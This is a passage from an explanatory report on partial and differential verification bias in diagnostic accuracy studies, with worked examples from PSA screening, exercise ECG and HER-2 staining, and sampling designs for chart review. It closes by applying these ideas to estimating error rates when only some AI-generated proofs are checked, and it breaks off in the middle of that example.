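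A prior lets a researcher calculate an answer from five counts and seven unknowns, but it adds information about these patients only if it comes from real knowledge about them. If the prior for k₀ covers 0.5 to 2 and k₁ is 1, the thallium counts can't narrow that range. Even with a hundred times as many patients in the same proportions, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 71.6% to 89.5%. With the actual number of patients, chance widens this to roughly 56% to 98%, including the margins of error at both ends.

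The details of a prior can therefore matter a great deal. Alonzo reports that Martinez and colleagues based their priors for sensitivity and specificity on the Begg–Greenes estimates, which pulls the result towards the missing-at-random answer and uses the same data twice. They gave the ratios Beta distributions. A standard Beta distribution covers only values from 0 to 1, so unless they rescaled it, the prior rules out the most likely situation in a clinic, where doctors verify ill patients more often.

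A simple check is to change the prior and see whether the result changes. De Groot, Dendukuri and colleagues did this in *Adjusting for Partial Verification or Workup Bias in Meta-Analyses* (2012) for a tissue-staining test that helps to select breast cancer patients for a drug. They combined 17 studies, eight of which seemed to have verified patients selectively. They used the other nine to estimate the share of patients with each staining score, and all 17 to estimate the share of patients at each score whom the reference standard confirmed as positive (the predictive values). Changing the form of the priors for differences between studies did not alter the results. The data could determine the answer because the method assumes that the predictive values are unbiased even in the selective studies, so the stable results are no evidence that this assumption holds.

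### When a sensitivity analysis is informative

The limits calculated without assumptions are narrow only if the unverified patients are few compared with the group that the accuracy figure describes. Alonzo's hypothetical screening test, with a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, shows how strict this condition is. Suppose doctors verify all 170 people who test positive and a share of the 830 who test negative, and find disease in that share at the same rate as in all 830.

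| Share of negatives verified | Limits for sensitivity | Limits for specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% to 97.6% | 47.4% to 90.2% |
| 90% | 44.2% to 81.6% | 89.0% to 90.0% |

With 90% of the negatives verified, specificity is known almost exactly, but the lower limit for sensitivity is still little more than half the true value. This is because the 83 unverified people are a large number relative to the 100 ill people, though not to the 900 healthy ones. When a condition is rare, the limits for sensitivity will usually be wide and mainly reflect how many patients went unchecked.

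Researchers can use Zhou's ratios to ask how extreme a ratio would have to be to change a decision. The thallium scan's estimated sensitivity stays above 70% unless, among patients with normal scans, ill patients were less than half as likely as healthy ones to have angiography (k₀ below 0.45, with k₁ at 1). That would be surprising if doctors tend to refer patients who worry them, so chance is the main threat to the conclusion that sensitivity exceeds 70%. For the estimate to reach 95%, k₀ would have to be at least 4.6. That is possible, given the ratio of about six in the needle study, but relying on it would require evidence about how these doctors chose patients.

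For the echocardiography study, where the corrected sensitivity was only 24%, k₀ would have to be nearly 6 for the estimate to reach 50%. Someone who knows why the doctors sent those 28 patients for angiography after a negative result could judge whether that is likely, but the analysis alone can't settle it.

Records of why patients went unverified can narrow the range. Zhou and Castelluccio's data did not distinguish among people who were never selected for assessment, people who were too frail and people who refused, so they had to combine them. Those never selected were probably missing at random, because the investigators had selected people by recorded scores and ages. If the reasons had been recorded, Zhou and Castelluccio would have needed a ratio only for those who refused or were too frail.

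## What was found when the usually unchecked patients were checked?

The only way to learn whether unverified patients resemble verified ones is to give them the reference standard too. A few studies have done this with people who would not normally receive it, most notably men with a low PSA and patients whose exercise test might turn out normal.

### Biopsies for men with low PSA

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial tested whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. It ran from 1993 to 2003 at 221 US centres and enrolled 18,882 healthy men aged 55 or over, all with a PSA of 3.0 ng/ml or less and a normal rectal examination. The investigators gave about half of them a placebo and repeated both checks every year for seven years. If a man's PSA rose above 4.0 or his examination was abnormal, they recommended a biopsy, as many doctors would in ordinary practice. Unusually, they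 also recommended a biopsy at the end of the trial to every man who had not been diagnosed with cancer.

In the placebo group, 2,950 men had this final biopsy although their PSA had never risen above 4.0 and their examinations had always been normal. The biopsies found cancer in 449 of them (15.2%).

| PSA (ng/ml) | Men with cancer |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 6.6% |
| 0.6–1.0 | 10.1% |
| 1.1–2.0 | 17.0% |
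| 2.1–3.0 | 23.9% |
| 3.1–4.0 | 26.9% |

Most of these cancers were low-grade. Only 67 had a Gleason score of 7 or more, meaning the tissue looked abnormal enough under the microscope to suggest a more aggressive cancer. The National Cancer Institute puts the share of men with a high-grade cancer at 2.3%.

In *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (2005), Thompson and colleagues used the placebo group to measure the accuracy of PSA. Of the 8,575 men in their analysis, 5,587 had at least one biopsy, and 1,225 of those had cancer.

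| PSA cutoff (ng/ml) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 38.9% |
| 2.1 | 52.6% | 72.5% |
| 3.1 | 32.2% | 86.7% |
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 93.8% |

At roughly the usual threshold, PSA missed about four in five cancers, which works out to about 250 detected and 970 missed among the biopsied men. If doctors had biopsied 75% of the men above the threshold and 10% of those below it, as in the imaging example, the naive sensitivity would have been 66% by the odds formula.

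### How far the trial's figures can be trusted

About a third of the men in the analysis never had a biopsy, but their missing results are unlikely to explain the low sensitivity. For the true sensitivity to be 50%, about 720 of these men would need to have both cancer and a PSA of 4.1 or above. Only about 520 of the biopsied men had a PSA that high, with or without cancer, and the investigators had recommended a biopsy to such men.

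The entry rules matter more, because the trial excluded men whose PSA was already above 3.0 and so left out many of the cancers that PSA detects most easily. The 20.5% sensitivity applies to repeat screening of men who started with a low PSA, and sensitivity could be considerably higher in men having their first test.

Biopsy is also an imperfect reference standard. According to the National Cancer Institute, the trial's final biopsy removed at least six small pieces of tissue. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study by Haas in which 12-sample biopsies of cadavers found only 36% to 53% of all prostate cancers, but 80% of the clinically significant ones. The trial must therefore have missed some cancers. If biopsies missed the same share at every PSA level, the estimated sensitivity would still be right, because cancers above and below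 the PSA cutoff would be undercounted by the same factor. But small cancers are harder to hit with a needle and probably raise PSA less, so the sensitivity for all cancers may be even lower than estimated.

Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports that cancers at low PSA values are less likely to be clinically significant, so it is debatable whether they should count as missed. PSA was also better at distinguishing men with aggressive cancers from other men than at distinguishing men with any cancer from men with none. The area under the ROC curve was 0.678 for any cancer, 0.782 for a Gleason score of 7 or more and 0.827 for a score of 8 or more. A low sensitivity for any cancer is therefore weaker evidence that PSA misses the dangerous ones.

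### The measured PSA figures beside the corrected ones

Punglia and colleagues had earlier used statistical methods to correct estimates of PSA's accuracy. *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer* (Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman, 2013) gives the Punglia group's figures for men under 60 at a cutoff of 4.1, which can be compared with the trial's results.

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Area under the curve |
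|---|---|---|---|
| Punglia, naive | 43% | 22% | 0.69 |
| Punglia, corrected | 18% | 2% | 0.86 |
| Prevention trial | 20.5% | 6.2% | 0.678 |

The correction brought the sensitivity and the false positive rate much closer to the trial's figures but moved the area under the curve far away from the trial's. Age doesn't seem to explain this gap. The trial's men were older, but the area was only 0.699 even in those under 70. A more likely explanation is that none of Punglia's younger men with the lowest PSA values had a confirmed cancer, whereas the trial later found cancer in one man in 15 even at values of 0.5 or below. Bradley and colleagues add that the correction estimated biopsy rates by category, which may have caused at least some of the change.

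The close match on sensitivity may be partly luck. A correction that assigns no cancers to men with the lowest PSA undercounts missed cases, so it should overestimate sensitivity. But the corrected estimate of 18% is slightly below the measured figure, which suggests that differences between the two groups of men had the opposite effect.

Bradley and colleagues also describe a later study, evidently the prevention trial, in which adjusting for the men without a biopsy changed the area under the curve only from 0.682 to 0.678. The change was small because nearly two thirds of the men had a biopsy, including thousands with a low PSA.

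*Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* corrected the test's sensitivity using Finnish screening data, in which missed cancers were those that came to light between screening rounds. Modelling the cancers that had not yet caused symptoms lowered the sensitivity at 4 ng/ml from 86.3% to 55.4%, which is still well over twice the trial's figure. The two studies screened different people and also counted different cancers. A biopsy can find a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, while the Finnish model starts from cancers that did. A corrected estimate can therefore differ from a measured one without either being wrong, because the two can describe different quantities.

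### Angiography agreed in advance

The exercise electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity while a patient exercises. Doctors look for changes in the ST segment, a part of the trace that can shift when the heart muscle gets too little blood. In most accuracy studies, patients had angiography because a doctor had decided they needed it, often after seeing the results of this test.

Froelicher and colleagues tried to break that link in *The electrocardiographic exercise test in a population with reduced workup bias* (1998). They recruited 814 patients with chest pain at 12 Veterans Affairs medical centres who agreed to have both the exercise test and angiography, so a normal exercise test was no longer a reason to skip the angiogram. Half the patients had coronary disease.

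Veterans Affairs patients are mostly men, so the closest comparison is with earlier figures for men, which MDedge gives as 70% sensitivity and 77% specificity.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier figures for men | 70% | 77% | 7.8 |
| Froelicher and colleagues | 45% | 85% | 4.6 |

Both changes are in the direction the odds formula predicts. Among 100 ill patients, the test would miss 55 rather than 30. Doctors who relied on the earlier figure would have been too quick to reassure patients with a normal result.

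Selective checking probably doesn't account for the whole difference. If checking depended only on the test result, it would raise the odds of sensitivity and lower the odds of specificity by the same factor. Compared with Froelicher's results, the earlier odds of sensitivity are 2.9 times as high, but the odds of specificity are lower by a factor of only 1.7. The earlier patients may also have had more severe disease, which is easier to detect and would raise sensitivity without lowering specificity.

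The design also left some selection in place, and the study's title describes it only as reduced. People had to reach one of these hospitals with chest pain and accept an invasive procedure. Those whose symptoms seemed too mild to justify an angiogram were presumably less likely to take part, so the 45% may not apply to them.

### A breast cancer test with some fully verified studies

De Groot and colleagues' meta-analysis of a breast cancer staining test allows another comparison, because nine of its 17 studies apparently verified patients regardless of their test results. The staining test detects a protein called HER-2 and is scored 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. The reference standard tests the tumour's genes for the same abnormality.

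| | All studies, bias ignored | All studies, corrected | Nine unbiased studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cutoff 2+ | 94% | 88% | 89% |
| Specificity, cutoff 2+ | 72% | 89% | 91% |
| Sensitivity, cutoff 3+ | 66% | 72% | 64% |
| Specificity, cutoff 3+ | 98% | 98% | 99% |

At the lower cutoff, ignoring the bias raised sensitivity by about five percentage points and lowered specificity by nearly twenty. The bias in the eight selective studies is larger than these gaps, because the first column averages those studies with the nine unbiased ones. The corrected figures are close to those from the unbiased studies, but this is not independent evidence that the correction works, because it takes the share of patients at each score from those same nine studies.

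At the higher cutoff, ignoring the bias appears to lower sensitivity instead of raising it. De Groot and colleagues think this is because laboratories were most likely to verify the ambiguous score of 2+. At the higher cutoff a 2+ counts as negative, so the extra checks find missed cases rather than true positives. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which side of the cutoff gets more checking, even for the same test and the same patients. The evidence is weaker at this cutoff. The uncorrected estimate of 66% is closer than the corrected 72% to the 64% from the unbiased studies, and all three estimates have wide intervals.

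### Two surveys of hundreds of studies

Comparisons for single tests don't show how much partial verification matters across medicine. Two groups looked for its average effect by comparing flawed and sound studies of the same test. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies covering 218 tests. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used.

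Both surveys measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, the product of the odds of sensitivity and the odds of specificity. They calculated a relative diagnostic odds ratio, which is the average odds ratio in studies with a particular flaw divided by the average in studies without it. A value of 2 means the test looks twice as good on this measure in the flawed studies, and a value of 1 means no difference.

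Rutjes and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies and obtained these results:

| Feature of the study | Studies with it | Relative odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial verification | 34 | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |
| Differential verification | 99 | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Retrospective data collection | 106 | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) |
| Severe cases compared with healthy people | 5 | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |

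One study found no consistent effect of partial verification and reported that an earlier survey by Lijmer and colleagues had not found one either. In that survey, differential verification, in which some patients get a different reference standard, roughly doubled the odds ratio.

A reader could take the 1.1 to mean that partial verification does little harm. The odds ratio cannot support that conclusion.

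### Why the odds ratio misses the bias

When checking depends only on the test result, the naive odds ratio, in the notation of the odds formula, is

(p₁a / p₀b) × (p₀d / p₁c) = ad/bc.

Both probabilities appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and leave the true odds ratio. This is why the odds ratio was 14 both before and after correction in the 500-person example. In Alonzo's screening test it is 36 with either full or partial verification (4 × 9 or 40 × 0.9), although a clinic would use the test very differently depending on which pair of accuracy figures it had.

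A survey of studies biased in this way should therefore find a relative odds ratio of 1, however severe the bias. Rutjes and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, partial verification may leave the odds ratio unchanged.

The surveys can reveal something about a different kind of selection. If verification also depends on true status, as described by Zhou's ratios k₁ (for positives) and k₀ (for negatives), the same algebra gives

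naive odds ratio = true odds ratio × k₁/k₀.

If doctors verify positives without regard to illness but favour negatives who look ill, k₁ is 1, k₀ is above 1, and the naive odds ratio is too low. If they favour ill patients equally in both groups, k₁ and k₀ cancel and the survey would again show no effect. A relative odds ratio near 1 is therefore some evidence that k₁ and k₀ were not very different on average in the 34 studies. The interval from 0.7 to 1.7 doesn't rule out a moderate difference, and large differences in opposite directions could cancel across studies.

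The odds ratio can also change when a test has more than two results, because patients within the positive or negative group can then be selected for checking by their score. In the staining meta-analysis, the odds ratio calculated from the pooled figures at the 2+ cutoff is about 40 when the bias is ignored and about 80 in the unbiased studies. About 27% of patients with an ambiguous score of 2+ had the abnormality, compared with 91% of those with 3+, so checking many 2+ patients made a positive result look less informative than it was.

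### Patients who never enter the study

Rutjes and colleagues counted only 7% of the studies in their survey as partially verified, whereas older reviews found verification bias in 26% to 94% of studies. The reviews covered different tests and periods, but some of the gap may come from how researchers assemble a study. If they search hospital records for patients who had both the index test and the reference standard, they leave out everyone who had only the index test, and the study looks fully verified. Rutjes and colleagues acknowledge that such people can be hard to identify when data collection is planned after the tests. Some studies with selective checking may therefore be in the survey's comparison group, which would make any difference harder to find.

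Philbrick found that of 205 consecutive exercise tests at two hospital laboratories, only 3%, or about six patients, would have been included in a typical accuracy study. The others were ineligible, had unclear results or never had angiography. Partial verification is therefore only one of several reasons why study patients may differ from those in the clinic, and its share of the error is hard to isolate.

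### Direction and size

Later reviews covered more than the odds ratio. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* found consistent evidence that partial verification affects accuracy estimates. Across the sources of bias it examined, effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity. But it counted the studies that reported an effect, which doesn't show how large the effect usually is. An earlier review, *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* (2004), concluded that evidence on the size of these biases was limited.

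The evidence on the direction of the bias is better. For PSA, the exercise test and the staining test at its lower cutoff, fuller checking was associated with lower sensitivity and higher specificity, as expected when doctors mostly verify positives. Sensitivity was lower by 25 points for the exercise test, about 22 for PSA and 5 for the staining test. These figures are rough guides at best, because each compares different groups of patients and includes differences in age, severity or entry rules. Researchers can't use them to correct the results of another test, because the size of the bias would depend on how doctors chose which patients to check.

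## How can checking be designed so that the error rate can be recovered?

Every correction so far depends on how doctors chose which patients to check, which they seldom record. Researchers who plan the checking in advance can choose patients with a random number generator instead. If it picks 100 of the 1,000 people who tested negative, each of them has a one in ten chance of getting the reference standard, whether ill or healthy. The study's design then ensures that results are missing at random, which researchers would otherwise have to assume about doctors' choices. The ratio k₀ in Zhou's method is 1 by construction, and positivity holds because nobody's chance is zero. The sample may still be unrepresentative by chance, but a formula can describe that kind of error.

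Random checks can be hard to justify in a clinic. *Verification bias* (O'Sullivan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) recommends them when a study has few missed cases, but warns that they may be expensive and may harm healthy people. It also cites a meta-analysis of a stool test for bowel cancer. Researchers studying this test often give a colonoscopy only to people who test positive, which causes verification bias. The test's pooled sensitivity was 70% in studies with the bias and 36% in studies without it. To avoid the bias, researchers have to give colonoscopies to some people who test negative.

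### Every flagged chart and a random sample of the rest

Random checks are easier to arrange for programs that search health records, because reading a patient's chart harms nobody. Tang and colleagues propose a plan for such programs in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*. The index test is an algorithm that flags patients who seem to have had a certain outcome, such as a cancer that came back, and the reference standard is a clinician's reading of the chart. The outcomes are usually uncommon, so the algorithm flags few patients. Tang and colleagues review every flagged chart and a simple random sample of the others.

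Let a be the number of flagged patients who had the outcome, n₀ the number of unflagged patients, m the number of unflagged charts reviewed, and s₀ the number of missed cases found in those m charts. Then

estimated missed cases = n₀ × s₀/m

estimated sensitivity = a ÷ (a + estimated missed cases).

This is the same arithmetic as the Begg–Greenes correction and inverse-probability weighting with a weight of n₀/m, except that here the researchers set the weight themselves.

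The estimated variance of the number of missed cases is

n₀² × (1 − m/n₀) × p(1 − p)/(m − 1), where p = s₀/m.

The factor (1 − m/n₀) is the finite-population correction, which applies because the charts come from a fixed list. As reviewers read more of the list, less remains to estimate, and the variance falls to zero when they have read it all.

Tang and colleagues calculate the confidence interval for the log odds of sensitivity and convert its ends back to percentages, which keeps them between 0% and 100%. The odds of sensitivity equal *a* divided by the number of missed cases, so the standard error of the log odds is the standard error of the number of missed cases divided by that number.

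### How many charts to review

The paper's data, for example, include 1,649 breast cancer patients whose recurrence status five years after diagnosis was known. The published accuracy figures imply that the algorithm flagged 190 of them, of whom 106 had a recurrence, and missed 50 recurrences among the other 1,459. Its true sensitivity was 106/156, or 68%.

A random sample of 175 unflagged charts would contain about six of the 50 missed recurrences. Without weighting, the reviewed charts would give a sensitivity of 106/112, or 95%. Weighting gives an estimate of 1,459 × 6/175 = 50 missed cases and a sensitivity of 106/156, or 68%. The standard error of the missed-case estimate is about 19, so the standard error of the log odds of sensitivity is about 19/50, or 0.38. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 50% to 82%, or about ±16 points.

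Suppose the researchers want ±10 points instead. Around a sensitivity of 68%, that requires a standard error of about 0.237 on the log odds. In the planning version of the variance formula, the square of this standard error is

(1 − p)/(p × m) × (n₀ − m)/(n₀ − 1).

With p = 50/1,459 and n₀ = 1,459, the solution is m = 374. Without the finite-population correction it would be about 500.

| Unflagged charts reviewed | Missed recurrences expected among them | Margin on sensitivity |
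|---|---|---|
| 175 | 6 | ±16 points |
| 374 | 13 | ±10 points |
| 852 | 29 | ±5 points |

Researchers don't know p before they start, so Tang and colleagues estimate it by adding up the algorithm's predicted probabilities of the outcome for all the unflagged patients. A wrong estimate has a limited effect on the margin of error here. If the algorithm had missed 25 recurrences instead of 50, 374 charts would still have given a margin of about ±10 points, and if it had missed 100, the margin would have been ±8.

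These margins apply only to the 1,649 patients on the list. Anyone estimating how the algorithm will do on future patients has to treat the 156 recurrences as a sample too, so the margin would be about ±7 points even if reviewers had read every chart.

### Simulated cohorts and a real one

Tang and colleagues tested the plan on simulated cohorts of 3,000 patients. They varied the share of patients with the outcome (5%, 10% or 20%), the algorithm's accuracy, the number of unflagged charts reviewed (150, 275 or 400) and other settings. They ran each of the resulting 162 scenarios 2,000 times. On average, the naive analysis overestimated sensitivity by 13 percentage points and underestimated specificity by 38. The weighted estimates had almost no bias, apart from the half-point in sensitivity mentioned earlier. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time for sensitivity and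 94% for specificity. In Cronin and Vickers's simulation of selective checking, the intervals around the corrected estimates contained the true value only 77% of the time.

The real data came from 3,336 patients with breast cancer at Duke University's health system. Four reviewers had read all the charts, so the right answers were known. For each of three endpoints, Tang and colleagues drew 500 samples of unflagged charts and compared the estimates with the truth. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error.

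| Recurrence within | Patients | Unflagged charts reviewed | True sensitivity | Average estimate | Typical error | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,503 | 125 | 63.0% | 65.5% | 13.6 points | 97.6% |
| 4 years | 2,051 | 150 | 64.7% | 65.7% | 11.1 points | 97.6% |
| 5 years | 1,649 | 175 | 67.9% | 69.4% | 8.0 points | 97.0% |

The average sensitivity estimates are slightly high because finding one missed case too few raises the estimate by more than finding one too many lowers it. The typical error in specificity was less than a tenth of a point, although at four years only about 90% of the intervals for specificity contained the true value.

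The typical error is large, at 14 points, because the three-year sample of 125 charts contains on average only two of the 40 missed recurrences. About one sample in nine contains none. Random sampling removes the bias, but an estimate based on so few missed cases is still imprecise. It does allow a valid interval when the sample contains no missed cases, which bootstrapping can't provide. Tang and colleagues find the largest number of missed cases for which a sample of this size would still contain none at least 2.5% of the time. For the three-year endpoint that number is 67, so the interval for sensitivity runs from 50% to 100%.

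The three groups of patients are smaller than 3,336 because the rule for including patients depended on the outcome. A patient with a recurrence was included however short her follow-up was, but a patient without one was included only if her chart covered the whole period. This makes recurrences look more common than they were in the full cohort, so the positive predictive values (50% to 56%) are probably too high for that cohort. The rule affects the right answers and the estimates equally, so it does not undermine the test of the sampling method.

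### Sampling more heavily where the risk is high

If the missed cases are concentrated among certain patients, it seems wasteful to spread the charts evenly. The standard way to divide them is Neyman allocation. The researcher sorts the unflagged patients into groups by predicted risk and gives each group a share of the charts in proportion to

(number of patients in the group) × √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of missed cases in that group. The square root is largest when p is one half, so the charts go where the outcome is hardest to guess.

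In a hypothetical example, an algorithm has missed 48 cases among 1,000 unflagged patients, and reviewers can read 100 charts. A simple random sample would estimate the number of missed cases with a standard error of 20.3.

| Missed cases among 800 low-risk patients | Missed cases among 200 high-risk patients | Charts given to the high-risk group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (1%) | 40 (20%) | 50 of 100 | 14.7 |
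| 32 (4%) | 16 (8%) | 26 of 100 | 20.0 |

In the first row, the algorithm's predicted risks separate the missed cases well, and the gain is worthwhile. In the second row, the high-risk patients are twice as likely to be missed cases, but there is almost no gain. The estimate is unbiased in both rows because the weights correct for the unequal chances of review.

To allocate the charts well, a researcher has to know where the missed cases are, so Tang and colleagues begin with a random pilot sample. They divide the unflagged patients into five groups by predicted risk and use the pilot to estimate the share of missed cases in each. They switch to Neyman allocation only if the projected variance of a simple random sample is more than 1.1 times that of Neyman allocation. In the simulations, this reduced the typical error by about 4% when the missed cases were strongly concentrated, and made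 little difference otherwise.

Risk-guided allocation gave no consistent benefit in the breast cancer data. Typical errors were slightly smaller than with simple random sampling at four years, but most were slightly larger at three and five years. Even if the allocation had been based on perfect knowledge of where the missed recurrences were, simple random sampling would have had only 1.08 to 1.24 times its variance. The pilot was also too small to provide that knowledge, because its 75 charts, about 15 per group, would have contained only one to three missed recurrences. With the method's small-sample adjustment, a group of 15 charts has an estimated rate of 3% if it contains no missed case and 9% if it contains one. A group can therefore receive two thirds more of the remaining reviews because of a single chart. Tang and colleagues treat risk-guided allocation as optional and base the number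 of charts on simple random sampling.

### If the sample is not quite random

The design protects the estimate only if reviewers check the cases drawn. They may fail to find some charts, and in a clinic some patients may refuse a biopsy. Tang and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem. After the random pilot, they made the odds of review 1.2 times as high for patients with the outcome as for others in the same risk group. The estimates of sensitivity and negative predictive value became too low, and fewer of their intervals contained the true value.

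If the same imbalance had applied to the whole sample of 175 charts in the five-year breast cancer data, the researchers would have estimated about 60 missed recurrences instead of 50, and a sensitivity of 64% instead of 68%. That difference is half the typical error from chance, but a larger sample would not reduce it. Researchers should therefore count the cases they drew but could not check, and calculate limits that need no assumption about those cases, as for the thallium data. The limits would be much narrower here because only 5 of the 175 charts were unchecked.

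A random sample also needs an accurate reference standard. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of AI programs that read chest x-rays for tuberculosis, recommends testing either everyone the program clears or a random sample of them, with suitable weights. It also describes a study of people living with tuberculosis patients, in which the routine test of a single sputum sample detected only 7 of 23 cases. If researchers gave only that test to a random sample of cleared people, they would find about a third of the missed cases in the sample, and weighting the results would carry that undercount into the estimate for everyone cleared.

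### Follow-up instead of a biopsy

Many studies avoid leaving patients unverified by giving those who test negative a different check, usually follow-up. This is called differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes an example from PIOPED, a large study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with a normal or nearly normal scan, 57 had angiography. The other 74 counted as free of a clot if none was found during follow-up.

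Follow-up is often the only ethical choice. *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care* describes a planned study of a stool test for inflammatory bowel disease in children. The researchers decided that they could not perform endoscopy on children who were unlikely to be ill, so they chose to follow those children for a year instead.

The bias arises if researchers treat the two checks as interchangeable. O'Sullivan and colleagues give the example of D-dimer, a blood test for clots in the leg. Patients with a positive result had an ultrasound scan, and those with a negative result had three months of follow-up. A clot that the blood test missed might dissolve unnoticed in that time, and researchers would then record the missed case as a correct negative result.

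Follow-up can also add cases. A child may have bowel disease too mild for an endoscopy to detect at the start, then get worse during the year and be diagnosed. The added cases may also include patients who fell ill only after the index test or were wrongly diagnosed.

Alonzo's hypothetical screening test shows how much the direction of the bias depends on these errors. Suppose all 170 people who test positive receive the reference standard, and the 830 who test negative, 20 of whom are ill, receive follow-up.

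| Follow-up of the 830 test-negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 80% | 90% | 36 |
| Finds only half of the 20 ill people | 89% | 90% | 73 |
| Finds half of them and wrongly diagnoses 2% of the healthy | 75% | 90% | 27 |

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states that using a better reference standard for positives than for negatives will overestimate both sensitivity and specificity. This happens in the second row, although specificity rises by only a tenth of a point. In the third row both are too low. A 2% error rate is enough to reverse the bias because healthy people outnumber missed cases by 40 to one. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, also concludes that the direction of the bias can vary.

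The table also helps to explain why the two surveys of accuracy studies found higher odds ratios with differential verification, although the increase in the later survey could have been due to chance. Follow-up that overlooks half of the missed cases doubles the odds ratio. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that the second reference standard tends to make the same mistakes as the index test, so the two agree more often than they should. For example, a blood test might miss a small clot that also causes no symptoms during follow-up. They also found that the effect of differential verification varied between groups of studies, as expected if some kinds of follow-up miss cases and others add them. The corresponding variation for partial verification was close to zero.

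### Keeping the two standards apart

De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard. They also show how to correct for differential verification, using a study of the elbow extension test. Patients who could not fully straighten the elbow had an x-ray. Those who could were to be called after 7 to 10 days and to return for an x-ray only if their answers met certain criteria. The study combined both groups and reported a high negative predictive value, which matters for ruling out a fracture.

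Contrary to the protocol, 181 patients with a negative test had an x-ray. De Groot and colleagues counted only the x-rays as verification and corrected for partial verification. The negative predictive value then fell below 97%, the minimum for the test to be useful. They conclude that the two reference standards should not be treated as a single standard.

The corrected figure is doubtful for the same reason as the one for needle samples from breast tumours. Doctors who break a protocol to order an x-ray may have a reason, such as a swollen elbow. If so, fractures were more common among the 181 patients they x-rayed than among the others with a negative test, and the correction exaggerated the number missed. The true number then lies between the two figures, since the one from telephone calls is too low and the corrected one is too high. If the researchers had chosen the 181 at random, the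 x-rays would have given an unbiased estimate of how many fractures the test missed, and of how many the telephone calls missed.

A third approach is a Bayesian model that treats every reference standard as imperfect and estimates the index test's accuracy against the unobserved true status. It can also estimate the test's accuracy against each standard. The model needs information about how often each standard is wrong. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, identified 51 methods for studies in which some patients lack the gold standard, and 48 of them leave those patients unverified instead of using results from a second standard.

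The weaker check is sometimes more useful. De Groot and colleagues point out that examining an appendix under a microscope reveals even slight inflammation, whereas follow-up shows whether the patient recovers without surgery. A doctor deciding whether to operate may care more about recovery. But it would be unethical to withhold surgery from every patient to find out, so a study that combines the two checks measures neither condition consistently.

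### What STARD and QUADAS ask

Two sets of standards cover unverified patients. STARD is for researchers reporting an accuracy study, and QUADAS is for reviewers judging such studies in a systematic review.

The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* describes reporting guidelines as recommendations about what to include in an article. The general version, from 2015, recommends that researchers explain how they handled missing reference standard results, justify their choice of reference standard if there were alternatives, and show the flow of participants in a diagram. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends it to tests that rely on AI. Researchers can comply with STARD even if they verified nobody with a negative result, as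 long as they report this. Readers then know that the study's sensitivity figure is unusable, but they still don't know the true sensitivity.

Reviewers use QUADAS to judge how serious the problem is. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form*, based on the previous version of the tool, includes a question under "Flow and Timing" about whether all patients received a reference standard. The current version, *Quadas-3* (2026), replaces that section with one called "Analysis". According to the University of Bristol, reviewers first describe the ideal trial for their question and draw a flow diagram for each study. They then assess the risk of bias for each accuracy estimate they select.

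Reviewers using QUADAS-2 judged the risk of bias for each study instead of for each accuracy estimate, which worked poorly for partial verification. If researchers review every flagged chart but only a handpicked few of the others, the positive predictive value can be sound while the sensitivity is badly wrong. Reviewers using QUADAS-3 judge each estimate separately, so they can accept the predictive value and reject the sensitivity.

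## Which AI outputs get checked, and which do not?

Checking a random sample of AI outputs would give an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but people rarely do this. They usually check the outputs a grader has selected, or the ones they are able to check.

| What decides whether an output is checked | Medical counterpart | What a correction needs |
|---|---|---|
| An AI grader's verdict | Angiography after an abnormal heart scan | The verdict on every output, and some checks of both flagged and cleared outputs |
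| Recorded difficulty, such as the field or length of a proof | Referral of older patients | The difficulty of every output, and some checks at each level |
| Difficulty that nobody recorded, such as a reader's trouble in following an argument | A doctor's unwritten impression | Information from outside the data |

Classic verification bias arises when checking depends on the grader's verdict. When people check only the easy outputs, checking depends instead on difficulty, whether or not anyone recorded how difficult each output was.

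Choosing which outputs to check by their difficulty can distort the grader's predictive values, while choosing them by the grader's verdict does not. Checking mainly easy outputs can also make the AI system look more reliable than it is, even if nobody uses a grader.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proofs, and experts check half of the easy ones and one in twenty of the hard ones. They ignore the grader's verdicts when choosing which proofs to check.

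| | Proofs | Wrong | Wrong and flagged by the grader | Checked | Wrong among checked | Wrong and flagged among checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 60 | 54 | 300 | 30 | 27 |
| Hard | 400 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 154 | 320 | 40 | 32 |

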